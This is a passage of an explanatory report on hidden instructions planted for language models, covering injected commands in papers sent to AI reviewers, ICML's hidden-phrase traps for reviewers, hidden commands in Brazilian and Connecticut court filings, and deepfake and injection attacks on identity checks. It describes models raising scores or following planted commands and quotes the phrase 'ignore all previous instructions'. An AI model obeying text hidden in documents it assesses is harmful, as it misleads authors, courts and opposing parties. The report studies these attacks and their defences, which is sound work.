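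The command may still have had an effect, because ten reviews per condition is a small sample and a model that gives a rejected paper 8 out of 10 has little room to become more favourable. Collu and colleagues later tested five commands from the preprints with 10 repetitions of four different review requests, and again found no measurable effect (*p* = 0.83). They suspect that the commands failed because they contradicted the reviewer's request.

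The same researchers then wrote stronger commands, phrased as extra requests from the reviewer and combined with a marker that imitates the start of a user's message. They tested these on 26 rejected papers. The most effective command raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.93 to 9.79. On two of the papers, the reasoning model o3's rating rose from 6.40 to 9.39 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 7.23 to 8.19. The researchers did not test a request for higher ratings on Claude Sonnet 4, but in all 40 attempts a different hidden message stopped it from writing a review.

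### Measuring the effect in both directions

High starting scores leave little room to measure an increase, so an experiment can also test whether added text lowers them. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. Each model reviewed the papers with no added text, with a sentence praising the paper and asking for high scores, and with a sentence condemning it and asking for low scores. The table gives the percentage of ratings that favoured acceptance, including borderline ones, for five of the models. The figure for human reviewers was 43 percent.

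| Model | No added text | Praise | Condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 100 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 17 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro already accepted 94 percent of papers, so praise could add only 6 points, but a single added sentence could reduce acceptance to 0 percent. Llama and DeepSeek hardly reacted to the added sentences, but they were not clearly safer. More than half of their ratings were not on the conference's scale, such as 4, so they may have ignored the added sentence for the same reason that they ignored the review form.

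Keuper put the sentences directly into the text that the models received, and tested separately whether hidden text would reach them. ChatGPT's website and a common text extraction program picked up white and tiny text. Gemini's website and software that worked from an image of the page did not. But Collu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash could detect their hidden text. Organisers therefore can't assume that a particular service is safe, especially since its provider can change how it processes PDFs.

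### Whether newer models resist

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large AI conference. They manipulated a font so that human readers saw a harmless line such as a copyright notice, while software extracted a command to ignore all previous instructions and give only a positive review. They then looked at the papers each model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the command.

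The table shows the results, in percentages, for papers submitted to ICLR in 2025. The last column is the product of the first and third columns of figures. It gives the share of all papers whose scores the command raised to 8 or more, which means "accept" on ICLR's scale.

| Model | Below 8 without command | Of these, scored higher with it | Of these, raised to 8 or more | Raised to 8 or more, of all papers |
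|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59.7 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.3 | 14.3 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 | 74.3 | 62.6 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 75.6 | 63.4 | 8.7 |

Only some newer models resist the hidden command. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, almost never raised a paper's score to 8 in response, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from May 2026, did so for most of the papers it had scored lower. The Gemini models' leniency distorted the scores even more than the command did. Gemini 3 Flash gave 87 percent of all the papers at least 8 without any manipulation, even though the conference had rejected about a quarter of the ICLR 2025 papers in the sample.

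A model that resists one hidden instruction may not resist another. Keuper's sentence of praise raised GPT-5 mini's acceptance rate from 54 to 100 percent, but the command that Li and colleagues used raised the scores of only 14 percent of the lower-scoring papers from ICLR 2025. The two experiments used different papers and thresholds. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned to disregard the well-known phrase about ignoring previous instructions but was still influenced by a plain statement that the paper was good. Li and colleagues tested few alternative wordings, and only on Gemini 3 Flash, where the wording made a larger difference than anything else they varied.

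### Screening manuscripts and its limits

Publishers can look for hidden text by comparing what software extracts from a manuscript with what a person sees on the page, as hireEZ does with résumés. *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper!* (Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for peer review and describes an earlier tool of the same kind, PhantomLint. Its developers ran it on more than 3,000 documents, including all ICML 2025 papers, and reported very few false alarms. Searching for suspicious phrases is less reliable, because authors can disguise the words.

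Authors can also influence a model without hiding anything. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) describes software that rewrites a paper's abstract to get a higher rating from an AI reviewer and leaves the science unchanged. Ratings on a 10-point scale rose by 1.31 with Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 with GPT-5.4 mini. The hidden command in Li and colleagues' experiment never raised GPT-5.4 mini's rating to 8 or more. The strongest version of the software succeeded in about 38 percent of cases, and in more than half of those where the model had first suggested rejection. It took about five minutes and cost about $1 for a 10-page paper.

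Rewording an abstract to get a higher score from an AI reviewer is gaming in the ordinary sense, since the abstract is a proxy that the author can improve without improving the research. Screening tools can't easily distinguish it from normal editing. Organisers would have to test whether their AI reviewer gives similar scores to different wordings of the same paper.

### How ICML caught reviewers with hidden phrases

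Conference organisers have used hidden instructions themselves, to identify reviewers who secretly used AI. ICML 2026 had two policies for reviewers. Policy A banned language models throughout reviewing, except for incidental use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Policy B allowed reviewers to use a model to understand the paper and polish their review, but not to judge the paper or write the review. Only reviewers who had chosen Policy A, or said they would accept either, had to follow Policy A.

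*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers enforced the promise. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF to a model and pasted its answer into the form would usually submit the two phrases as well.

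A person checked every review that the method flagged. This mattered because an honest reviewer might quote the hidden phrases in order to report them. The organisers confirmed violations by 506 reviewers in 795 reviews, about 1 percent of all reviews at the conference, and deleted those reviews. They also deleted every other review by the 51 reviewers who had violations in more than half of their reviews, and removed those reviewers from the pool.

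Many of the 506 were reciprocal reviewers, who reviewed in return for having their own papers considered. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of submissions, because their designated reciprocal reviewer had broken the promise. The organisers first put the number of these reviewers at 506, then corrected it to 398. There were fewer reviewers than rejected papers because one person could be responsible for several papers.

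They did not use general detectors of AI-written text. These detectors have trouble distinguishing reviews written by a model from reviews only polished by one. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, 2026) also found it difficult to identify AI text in individual reviews.

### The chance of a false accusation

ICML's method comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. They explain that organisers should not just look for phrases that people rarely use, because a reviewer who happens to like one would be accused repeatedly. If the organisers choose the phrase at random, separately for each paper, a reviewer's habits no longer matter.

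Suppose the organisers hide one of 1,200 possible opening phrases in each paper. An honest review can open with at most one of them, and the reviewer doesn't know which one the organisers picked, so the chance of a match is at most 1 in 1,200, whatever the reviewer's style.

That is too high for a conference with thousands of reviews, so Rao and colleagues limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of flagging even one honest review. Suppose 60 of 10,000 honest reviews open with one of the 1,200 phrases. The other 9,940 can't be flagged. Each of the 60 has a 1 in 1,200 chance of matching the phrase for its own paper, so the chance of any false accusation is at most 60/1,200, or 5 percent.

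A standard method, the Bonferroni correction, would instead divide the 5 percent equally among the 10,000 reviews, allowing each a 1 in 200,000 chance of being wrongly flagged. No test with 1,200 phrases can meet that standard, so the correction would prevent any review from being flagged. If too many reviews contain possible phrases, Rao and colleagues' method sets aside the reviews or phrases responsible for the most matches. The guarantee still holds because this happens before anyone looks up which phrase belonged to which paper.

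ICML's use of two phrases makes a coincidence far less likely. A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.5 billion different pairs (170,000 × 169,999 / 2), so the chance of picking any given pair is below one in ten billion, as the organisers state. But an honest review that contains seven of these phrases contains 21 pairs (7 × 6 / 2), which raises its chance of containing the chosen pair to 21 in 14.5 billion, or about one in 690 million.

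The organisers report a family-wise error rate of 0.0001 for the reviews under Policy A but do not show the calculation. In a made-up example that gives a rate of similar size, 80,000 honest reviews with seven dictionary phrases each would contain 1.68 million pairs of phrases, and the chance of flagging at least one of these reviews would be about 1.68 million divided by 14.5 billion, or 0.00012.

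The reported rate is a 1 in 10,000 chance that coincidence would lead to even one false flag across the whole conference. If the rate applied to each review separately, 80,000 honest reviews would produce about eight false flags on average.

The rate covers only matches that occur by chance, so the organisers also needed human checks. A match also does not show how much of the review the model wrote. Agarwal and colleagues conclude only that the reviewer used a model at some point, which was enough to break Policy A. A match would prove less under Policy B, because reviewers were allowed to upload the paper and have a model polish their text.

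### How many reviewers escaped

The method's precision is probably very high, but nobody knows its recall. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 percent of the time. Rao and colleagues had found higher rates with older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An invented citation hidden in white text appeared in 98.6 percent of the reviews, and more than 94 percent of watermarked reviews kept their watermark after another model paraphrased them.

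Agarwal and colleagues accept that the method is easy to get around, particularly once people know about it, as they did for almost the entire review period. A reviewer could remove the instruction or edit the model's answer. The organisers say they expected to catch only the most careless cases and still found 795. The true number of violations could be much higher.

### Objections from reviewers and authors

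When ICML rejected a paper because of one author's review, co-authors who had broken no promise lost their submission too. The organisers had warned that violations could lead to the rejection of a reviewer's own papers, and they point out that the reviewers had explicitly agreed to the rule. They say they regret the disruption to the review process but do not directly address the effect on co-authors. Collective punishment gives co-authors a reason to watch each other, but it is hard to see how they could check what a colleague does with someone else's confidential manuscript.

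Others object that organisers are making hidden text normal. When NeurIPS put hidden prompts in submitted papers in 2026, Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, wrote that a trap "that presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Auer had seen a prompt after converting a PDF to a Word document, assumed that the authors had put it there, and rejected their paper. He reversed the rejection after finding a prompt in a second paper, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). When reviewers asked about the prompts, the NeurIPS committee told them not to penalise the authors, but reviewers who never ask do not get this advice.

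Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed for NeurIPS. If the organisers used the same phrases throughout, Rao and colleagues' guarantee would not protect a reviewer who habitually wrote them. One of the phrases reviewers found was "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write. The committee declined to discuss the details because that would make the method less effective.

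Nihar Shah, who helped develop the method and was ICML's scientific integrity chair, calls hidden prompts "viable and feasible" and says researchers gave the strategy "overwhelming support". He says they were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI reviews without any effort. Agarwal and colleagues also appeal to trust, arguing that a conference has to act when people break rules they agreed to. Atito thinks the conferences put too much blame on reviewers and leave the larger problems of peer review unsolved.

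### Probes that block or expose AI reviews

A watermark reveals AI use only after the reviewer has submitted the review. Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin have tested other kinds of defensive instruction, which they call integrity probes. One makes the model refuse to review the paper. Another makes it replace some letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, which software can detect. A third directs the reviewer to a link that notifies the organisers if the reviewer opens it.

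The study, published in *Scientometrics* in July 2026, ran 100 real papers through ChatGPT and Gemini and collected 42,000 outputs, according to Search Engine Journal. The refusal and the web address worked more than 98 percent of the time on both systems. The Cyrillic letters appeared in 94 percent of ChatGPT's reviews and 88 percent of Gemini's. Instructions asking for a positive review, as a dishonest author might, also succeeded more than 98 percent of the time. An earlier version, *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (Torrielli, Locci and colleagues, 2026), reported lower overall rates of 78 percent for ChatGPT and 86 percent for Gemini in 5,600 experiments.

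These rates measure how often the model followed the hidden instruction, not how often the probe would catch a real reviewer. A refusal stops a careless reviewer but also reveals that the file contains a hidden instruction, so a determined reviewer can remove it and try again. A silent watermark doesn't alert the reviewer, but it can catch only reviewers who submit the model's text.

Probes and dishonest commands both work because the model follows text inside a document that it should only be assessing. A model that ignored all such text would protect organisers from dishonest authors but would also make the probes useless. Similarly, software that strips hidden text from a PDF removes the organisers' instruction along with the author's. Organisers who want both defences have to screen the manuscript when it arrives and add their probe afterwards, but a reviewer with the same software can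 still remove the probe.

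## Hidden instructions in court filings in Brazil and Connecticut

Litigants have also hidden commands to language models in court filings. An author who hides a command in a manuscript is counting on a reviewer to break the rules by using AI, but some courts use AI openly. Judges and their staff in Brazil's labour courts use a system called Galileu to help analyse filings and draft decisions. In May 2026 a judge fined two lawyers after Galileu flagged a hidden command in their petition. Three months later, a judge in Connecticut punished a similar attempt in a court that used no AI to review filings.

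### A farm worker's claim in Parauapebas

In the Brazilian case, a machine and tractor operator who had worked on a farm in the northern state of Pará sued his employer in July 2025 for overtime and other payments. His lawyers' petition contained a line of white text on a white background. According to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*, the line instructed any AI to contest the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, whatever other command it received.

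Galileu raised an alert and blocked the suspicious content. A regional labour court in southern Brazil developed the system, and the national council for the labour courts adopted it nationwide, according to Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial*. The council's rules require human supervision. Folhapress' *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026) describes how the court changed the text colour to reveal the hidden words. The judge, Luiz Carlos de Araújo Santos Júnior, decided what to do only after this check.

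The wording fits an attack on the employer's lawyers better than an attack on the court, because contesting a petition is the defendant's job. The judge concluded that the worker's lawyers were targeting both, and wanted any AI used by the employer's lawyers to produce a superficial defence and any AI used by the court to produce a compromised draft judgment. According to Lerer's *When Text Became a Weapon*, the employer never filed a response or came to the hearing. The worker won part of his claim.

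### The fine and the lawyers' defence

On 12 May 2026 the judge fined the two lawyers 10 percent of the amount claimed, or R$84,250 (about $16,000). The legal maximum was 20 percent. He accepted that the command had done no concrete harm to the proceedings, but he wanted the penalty to teach a lesson and protect the credibility of the courts' software. He did not punish the worker, because drafting a petition is the lawyer's responsibility. Three days later the Pará bar association suspended both lawyers for 30 days as a precaution and opened disciplinary proceedings.

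The lawyers denied trying to manipulate the judge or his staff and said they had only tried to protect their client from the AI. One of them said separately that she was a former partner of the other, worked on different kinds of cases and had not had access to the file before the judgment.

A command to go easy on a petition and accept its documents gives the client an advantage, and the lawyers hid it from the other side. A lawyer may reasonably worry that software will misread a petition, but such a command does not make a misreading less likely. These lawyers could have openly asked the court not to use AI on the file, or to check its output carefully. According to Jornal do Tocantins' *Comando oculto*, the judge held that planting a hidden command is not part of defending a client.

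The lawyers said they expected to get the decision reversed. Veja's *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial*, published in October 2026, repeated that statement and mentioned no ruling on an appeal.

### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing a weight-loss surgery company in Connecticut over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. He had asked for a default, a ruling against an opponent who has failed to take a required step in time, and the chief clerk had refused. On 24 July 2026 he filed a new motion for default that contained instructions in tiny white type. They directed any AI model that processed the document to agree with it and work towards reversing the clerk's refusal. A second filing that day contained a shorter version of the instructions.

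Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space in the two filings while reading the case on paper, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026). On 31 July he ordered Elliott to explain himself at a hearing and warned the parties about concealing text. Elliott then hid more messages, though none contained instructions to AI. One was a link to a comic video, and in another, on the morning of the hearing, he wrote that he hoped nobody could see it.

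Spader had already denied the motion after reading a printed copy, so the command did not affect the ruling. He imposed a sanction anyway on 6 August, writing, "The wrong lies in the attempt" (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*).

Connecticut had adopted a rule on AI only months earlier, but it requires people to verify an AI tool's output, such as case citations, and does not cover corrupting the input to another person's tool. Spader therefore relied on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings and on the promise of good faith that every filing carries. He found no American decision on the point and cited the Parauapebas decision, which he had translated with Google's Gemini. His court, unlike the Brazilian one, did not use AI, but he thought this made no difference because Elliott's instruction was meant for any tool that any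 reader might use.

### The comparison with a secret message to the judge

Spader compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one side speaks to the judge about the case without the other side's knowledge. Courts generally forbid this because the opponent can't answer an argument they haven't heard. Similarly, the defendant's lawyers would have replied only to the visible motion, though an AI tool summarizing it might have followed the hidden instructions. Spader also compared the hidden text to a party arranging for an automated agent to communicate secretly with a juror, in a remark quoted in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*.

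Hidden text is in one respect worse than a private letter to a judge, because the judge knows about the letter and can show it to the other side, but may not know that a summary is slanted. The comparison fits less well when the text reaches the opponent's software instead, as it could have in both cases, because nobody has communicated secretly with the judge. The harm then is that the opponent's lawyers may miss a weakness in the filing and never raise it.

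### The "audit" defence

At the hearing, Elliott described himself as a dutiful citizen who was auditing the court's AI systems. Some of the court's orders had consisted of the single word "DENIED", and he said he had to find out whether anyone was reviewing his filings. He said that he had copied part of the instructions into the second filing by mistake and that the later messages were jokes.

Explaining the audit to 404 Media, he said that if the court had an AI system, the system's response would confirm that it had processed the document, and if the court had none, nobody would ever discover the instruction.

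Neither part of this argument holds. The court had no such system, and a person discovered the text anyway. An AI system could also process the document without revealing its use. When 404 Media uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, it ruled against Elliott. It mentioned the hidden text only when the reporters asked, and then replied that it had noticed the instruction and ignored it. That was a single test of one chatbot, but it shows that Elliott could not have learned from an unfavourable ruling whether the court used AI. A favourable ruling would have been just as ambiguous, since the judge might have agreed with him.

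A neutral marker, like the phrases that ICML hid in papers, would have been a better test. Elliott instead wrote an instruction that asked for the result he wanted, as did the authors who used the "trap" defence. Spader pointed out that Elliott could have raised the court's possible use of AI openly, and treated the concealment as evidence of a malicious purpose.

### Why the sanction was paper filing

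Elliott can no longer file electronically and must bring every document to the clerk's office on paper, but his case continues. Spader called the restriction "the narrowest measure that reliably addresses the conduct", according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*. A fine would still have left Elliott able to hide text in his next electronic filing.

According to the law firm Alston & Bird, Elliott's lack of a lawyer also led Spader to keep the sanction narrow and make sure that Elliott still had access to the court. Courts give people without lawyers some latitude, but QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026) reports that Spader held that it covers their lack of legal training, not misuse of the process. The judge in Parauapebas was dealing with professionals, whom he could fine in proportion to the claim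 and refer to a body with the power to suspend them, whereas Elliott had no licence to suspend.

Elliott objected that staff may later scan a paper filing and that the scan could pick up light grey text. He is right that paper does not rule out every trick. But a careful reader has a chance of seeing any text a scanner can pick up from the page, whereas white text disappears when someone prints the document.

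The remedy is hard to use elsewhere. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, note that the US patent office charges $400 for filing on paper and a separate surcharge for applications that are not in Word's DOCX format. Its examiners also use AI to search for similar inventions. Bush and Gray think the deterrent there has to be the consequences of hiding instructions, which can include losing the ability to enforce the patent.

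### What each safeguard would miss

Galileu's screening stopped the command before the language model processed it. In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Jones Walker contrasts this with Vincent, an AI assistant for lawyers that lacked such a check. In December 2025 security researchers hid text in a document, disguised as a witness quotation. When they asked Vincent to extract the document's quotations, a fake login page appeared that would have sent the user's password to an attacker. Vincent's developer has since fixed the flaw.

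As with résumés, screening for concealed text misses visible commands and false claims. It also protects only the tools whose input is screened. Galileu's alert would not have helped the employer's lawyers if they had pasted the petition into a chatbot. Some alerts will be false, because scanned and accessible documents often contain invisible text for legitimate reasons. Bush and Gray therefore advise treating an alert as a reason for a person to look, as the judge in Parauapebas did before he fined anyone.

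A judge who decides from the visible page is safe from hidden commands even without noticing them. Spader would have denied the motion whether or not he had found the white text. He found it partly by luck, because it left gaps that looked strange in print. A line squeezed into a normal margin might not have. Courts want AI summaries to save time, and reading every filing in full gives up most of that saving. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, warned in 2025 that hidden text could bias a summary, distort a check on whether a filing follows the rules, or influence how a court sorts its cases. A judge who then reads only the summary, or only the filings that the software ranks as urgent, loses the protection of deciding from the visible page.

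A court that penalizes the attempt does not have to prove that the command changed anything. Proving that would be difficult, because it would require knowing what the model would have written without the command. But a court can punish only the attempts it finds, and to deter people, the threat of a penalty has to outweigh the possible gain.

Suppose two lawyers earn 30 percent of whatever their client wins, and a hidden command increases the expected award by 5 percent of the claim if nobody finds it. They gain 1.5 percent of the claim if the command goes unnoticed and lose 10 percent if the court fines them as the judge in Parauapebas did. On those made-up figures, the lawyers profit on average unless courts catch more than about 13 percent of such filings (1.5 divided by 11.5). The risk of suspension lowers that threshold, and a smaller fine raises it.

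### Undetected filings and deterrence

Nobody knows what share of hidden instructions courts catch. Both cases involved white text, which is among the easiest kinds to find, and the Connecticut plaintiff repeated his instructions so often that they left visible gaps. Litigants who hid their commands better, or whose opponents and judges never looked, would not appear in any ruling. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of how common the practice is or what a typical attempt looks like. They also can't show how often such commands work, because a command that works unnoticed produces an ordinary-looking decision.

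Brazilian judges have punished others for hidden instructions since May. In June, a judge in the state of Paraíba fined a lawyer a total of R$32,800 for hiding commands in a petition, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). On 1 October, Maia (2026) reported in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* that Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes had fined another lawyer R$5,000. That lawyer was representing a man accused over the 8 January 2023 attacks on Brazil's government buildings.

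These cases do not prove that the first fine failed to deter anyone. Lawyers may have filed the documents before they heard of the fine, since the petition in Parauapebas was about ten months old when the judge ruled. Judges are also looking harder for hidden prompts, which by itself raises the number of cases they find. A technical note for judges in Minas Gerais, CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), explains how to identify and prevent hidden prompts. The state courts of Acre adopted it in July, along with a federal court's security protocol.

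Elliott's behaviour is the only direct evidence of how someone responded to a warning. He stopped writing instructions to AI but kept hiding text.

Courts could check a random sample of old filings for hidden text by comparing the extracted text with the visible page, then repeat the check on filings made after the fines became widely known. Outside researchers could do the same where filings are public. 404 Media found Elliott's hidden messages in copies it downloaded from the Connecticut courts' website.

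## Faked faces and video in remote identity checks

Banks and public agencies use remote identity checks to decide over the internet whether applicants are who they claim to be. The person interfering with such a check is usually an impostor applying under someone else's name, whereas the lawyers in Brazil and the plaintiff in Connecticut filed under their own names, so the courts knew whom to punish. If an impostor passes, the operator opens an account or pays a benefit in the wrong name, and the person impersonated may learn of it only when a lender asks for repayment.

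### From the document to the decision

The applicant first photographs an identity document, such as a passport or driving licence, and software checks the image for signs of forgery. The applicant then takes a selfie or a short video. Software scores how closely the face in it matches the portrait on the document, and a liveness test estimates whether a live person was in front of the camera. Depending on the results, the system accepts the applicant, refuses them or refers the case to a member of staff.

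The comparison shows only that two images resemble each other, so a good match proves little if an impostor supplied both. A 34-year-old man from Amsterdam used manipulated identity documents and selfies to open 47 accounts in other people's names at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, according to Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*. Some of the documents came from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat, according to DutchNews' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). Criminals then used the accounts to swindle others by posing as bank helpdesk staff. In June 2026 a court sentenced the man to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended, and ordered him to pay the bank more than €13,000. Police arrested a second suspect on 28 October, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Man (38) verdacht van oplichting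 bank blijft langer vastzitten*.

The bank started investigating in May 2025 after an internal alert about one account. The passport showed a woman and the selfie showed a man, according to prosecutors in Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank*. The bank had already opened the account, although anyone comparing the two pictures could have seen the mismatch.

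### In front of the camera and behind it

In a presentation attack, an impostor shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photo, a mask or a video playing on a screen. Police in Gujarat, India, arrested four people whom they accuse of doing this with AI-generated videos of victims blinking, according to NDTV's *Gemini To Meta*. The group allegedly used the videos to change the phone numbers linked to victims' profiles in Aadhaar, India's national identity system. It then allegedly received the one-time passwords on its own phones, opened bank accounts and applied for loans in the victims' names.

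In an injection attack, the impostor instead bypasses the camera and feeds false images or video directly into the system behind it. Dutch prosecutors described the ABN AMRO fraud this way. Such an attack differs from prompt injection because the images or video contain no instructions for a model to follow.

Filming a fake leaves traces, such as glare from a screen or the edge of a sheet of paper. Injected video has no such traces, so a test designed for presentation attacks can miss it. A laboratory that holds masks and screens up to a phone therefore learns little about attacks that bypass its camera. Better liveness tests may even encourage injection. According to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta, a director at the testing company CLR Labs, explained that the best systems easily recognise a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass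 the camera.

The testing standards follow the same division. ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing how well a system detects presentation attacks. For injection attacks, the European standards body CEN published a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, in November 2024. This first edition, CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), was provisional, with an initial life of three years, and a new edition followed in 2026. Under the new edition, a laboratory tests injected fakes and legitimate users but not presentation attacks, according to the Swedish standards institute's summary, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026). A product can therefore meet either standard without being tested against the other kind of attack, so a buyer needs to ask for both results.

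An international standard for detecting injection attacks, ISO/IEC 25456, is also in development. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* explains that the standard started from the European specification. Its first working draft dates from April 2025.

### What each defence verifies

| Defence | What it verifies | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
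| Liveness test | The images look like a live person in front of a camera | Realistic video fed in behind the camera |
| Virtual-camera detection and device attestation | The images come from a real camera on an unmodified device | A fake held up to that camera |
| Challenge and response | The person on screen reacts to a request made just now | A live face swap that copies the impostor's movements |
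| Checks against other records | The details are real and the phone, address and device look normal | An impostor with stolen details and a clean history |
| Referral to a person | The case makes sense to a trained reviewer | A fake that fools the reviewer, or a reviewer who colludes |

A passive liveness test analyses images that the applicant has already taken, while an active one requires the applicant to do something, such as blink or turn their head. A good fake can get past either kind. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) cites an earlier finding that an animated face made from a single photograph can get past typical liveness systems. The paper proposes using the phone's movement during the selfie as additional evidence, because this movement does not depend on how the face looks.

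A virtual camera is a program that other software treats as a camera but that can pass on any video. The detector in *Virtual camera detection* (2025) uses no visual information, so a more realistic face does not help an impostor. With device attestation, the phone supplies cryptographic evidence that its hardware and software are genuine. Both methods cause problems for some honest applicants, because some people use a virtual camera to blur their background in video calls and others have modified their phones for harmless reasons.

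A random challenge defeats a prerecorded video but is less reliable against software that swaps faces live. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested gestures in 108 live sessions with six people and two face-swapping programs. Some gestures made the fakes easier to detect and others added little or nothing, although companies often choose them by intuition. The attacks also took longer to pass the gesture check. This delay gave an AUC of 0.732, meaning a randomly chosen attack looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest session about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Refusing everyone who was slow would also exclude honest people who react slowly, and faster face-swapping software would make the delay less useful.

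Checks against other records work even when the faked face is convincing. An operator can check whether the named person has died, whether their phone number has just moved to a new SIM card, or whether one device has submitted many applications. It can also search for the same face among its existing customers. The judge in the ABN AMRO case noted that the face shape, hairstyle and beard in the manipulated photos matched the defendant's, so such a search might have linked some of the 47 accounts.

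Notifying the person named in the application can expose a fraud that every other check missed, but only if the message reaches that person. In Gujarat, a message to the newly changed phone number would have gone to the fraudsters.

### What NIST requires

US federal agencies have had to follow NIST's digital identity standard since 2019. The current edition of its part on identity checks, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), sets limits for several kinds of error.

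| Error | NIST's limit |
|---|---|
| Face comparison matches the wrong person | 1 in 10,000 |
| Face comparison fails to match the right person | 1 in 100 |
| System accepts a fake shown to the camera | Below 7% |
| Document check accepts a forgery | 10% |
| Document check refuses a genuine document | 10% |

The document limits are loose enough that a service could refuse one in ten people with genuine documents and still comply. It could also accept one forgery in ten, although the impostor would still have to pass the face checks. If the document and face checks failed independently, an impostor with a forged document would pass both less than 0.7 percent of the time (10 percent of 7 percent). But someone who can forge a convincing document may also be good at faking a face, so the real figure could be higher. The document limits apply to software that examines images, not to cryptographic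 checks such as reading the chip in a passport.

NIST requires technical controls that increase confidence that a genuine sensor produced the images, such as detecting a virtual camera or an emulated device, but it sets no maximum error rate for injected video. Services must also analyse all submitted media for signs of manipulation, test their software against available fakes and, if asked, share the rate of missed fakes with the organisations that rely on them. NIST only recommends device attestation or camera authentication. It requires random cues, such as asking someone to move an object in front of their face, in video sessions with a member of staff but not in fully automated checks.

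Services must check death records. After a successful identity check, they must also send a notice to a validated address or phone number, with instructions for anyone who did not apply. Most of the other record checks are recommendations. A service may search for duplicate faces, but at most 1 in 1,000 searches may wrongly report a match. With 100,000 honest applicants, that limit allows 100 false matches, which is one reason NIST forbids refusing anyone because of such a search until a person has reviewed it.

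NIST requires staff who compare faces to be trained and to be assessed every year. Staff on video calls must learn to look for signs of a fake, such as lag and inconsistent skin tone. Services also need controls against collusion by their own employees. For applicants who can't complete the usual process, NIST recommends trusted referees, who are trained to help people such as those without the required documents, disabled people and victims of identity theft. Every service must give refused applicants a way to complain that is easy to find and use.

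### Impostors admitted and honest users refused

Testers of liveness systems report two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system classifies as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that it classifies as attacks.

Suppose an operator runs 100,000 checks, and 500 of them are attacks. A system that misses 5 percent of attacks admits 25 impostors and stops 475. If it also wrongly refuses 2 percent of the 99,500 honest users, that is 1,990 people. About four in five of the people it refuses are honest, because only 0.5 percent of the checks are attacks.

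Allowing a second try would cut the number of honest people refused from 1,990 to about 40, but raise the number of impostors admitted from 25 to about 49, if every attempt had the same independent chance of error. In practice the trade-off is probably worse, because an honest person in a dim room with an old phone is likely to fail again for the same reason, while an impostor can improve the fake between attempts, much as the European bank's loan officers kept adjusting their entries.

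The operator can also make the test stricter or more lenient. Since almost all users are honest, the operator will hear from far more people who were wrongly refused than victims of impostors, and may feel pressure to relax the test. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, warn that relaxing a system because it performs badly in poor conditions can weaken its detection of attacks in good conditions too.

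### Independent tests of liveness systems

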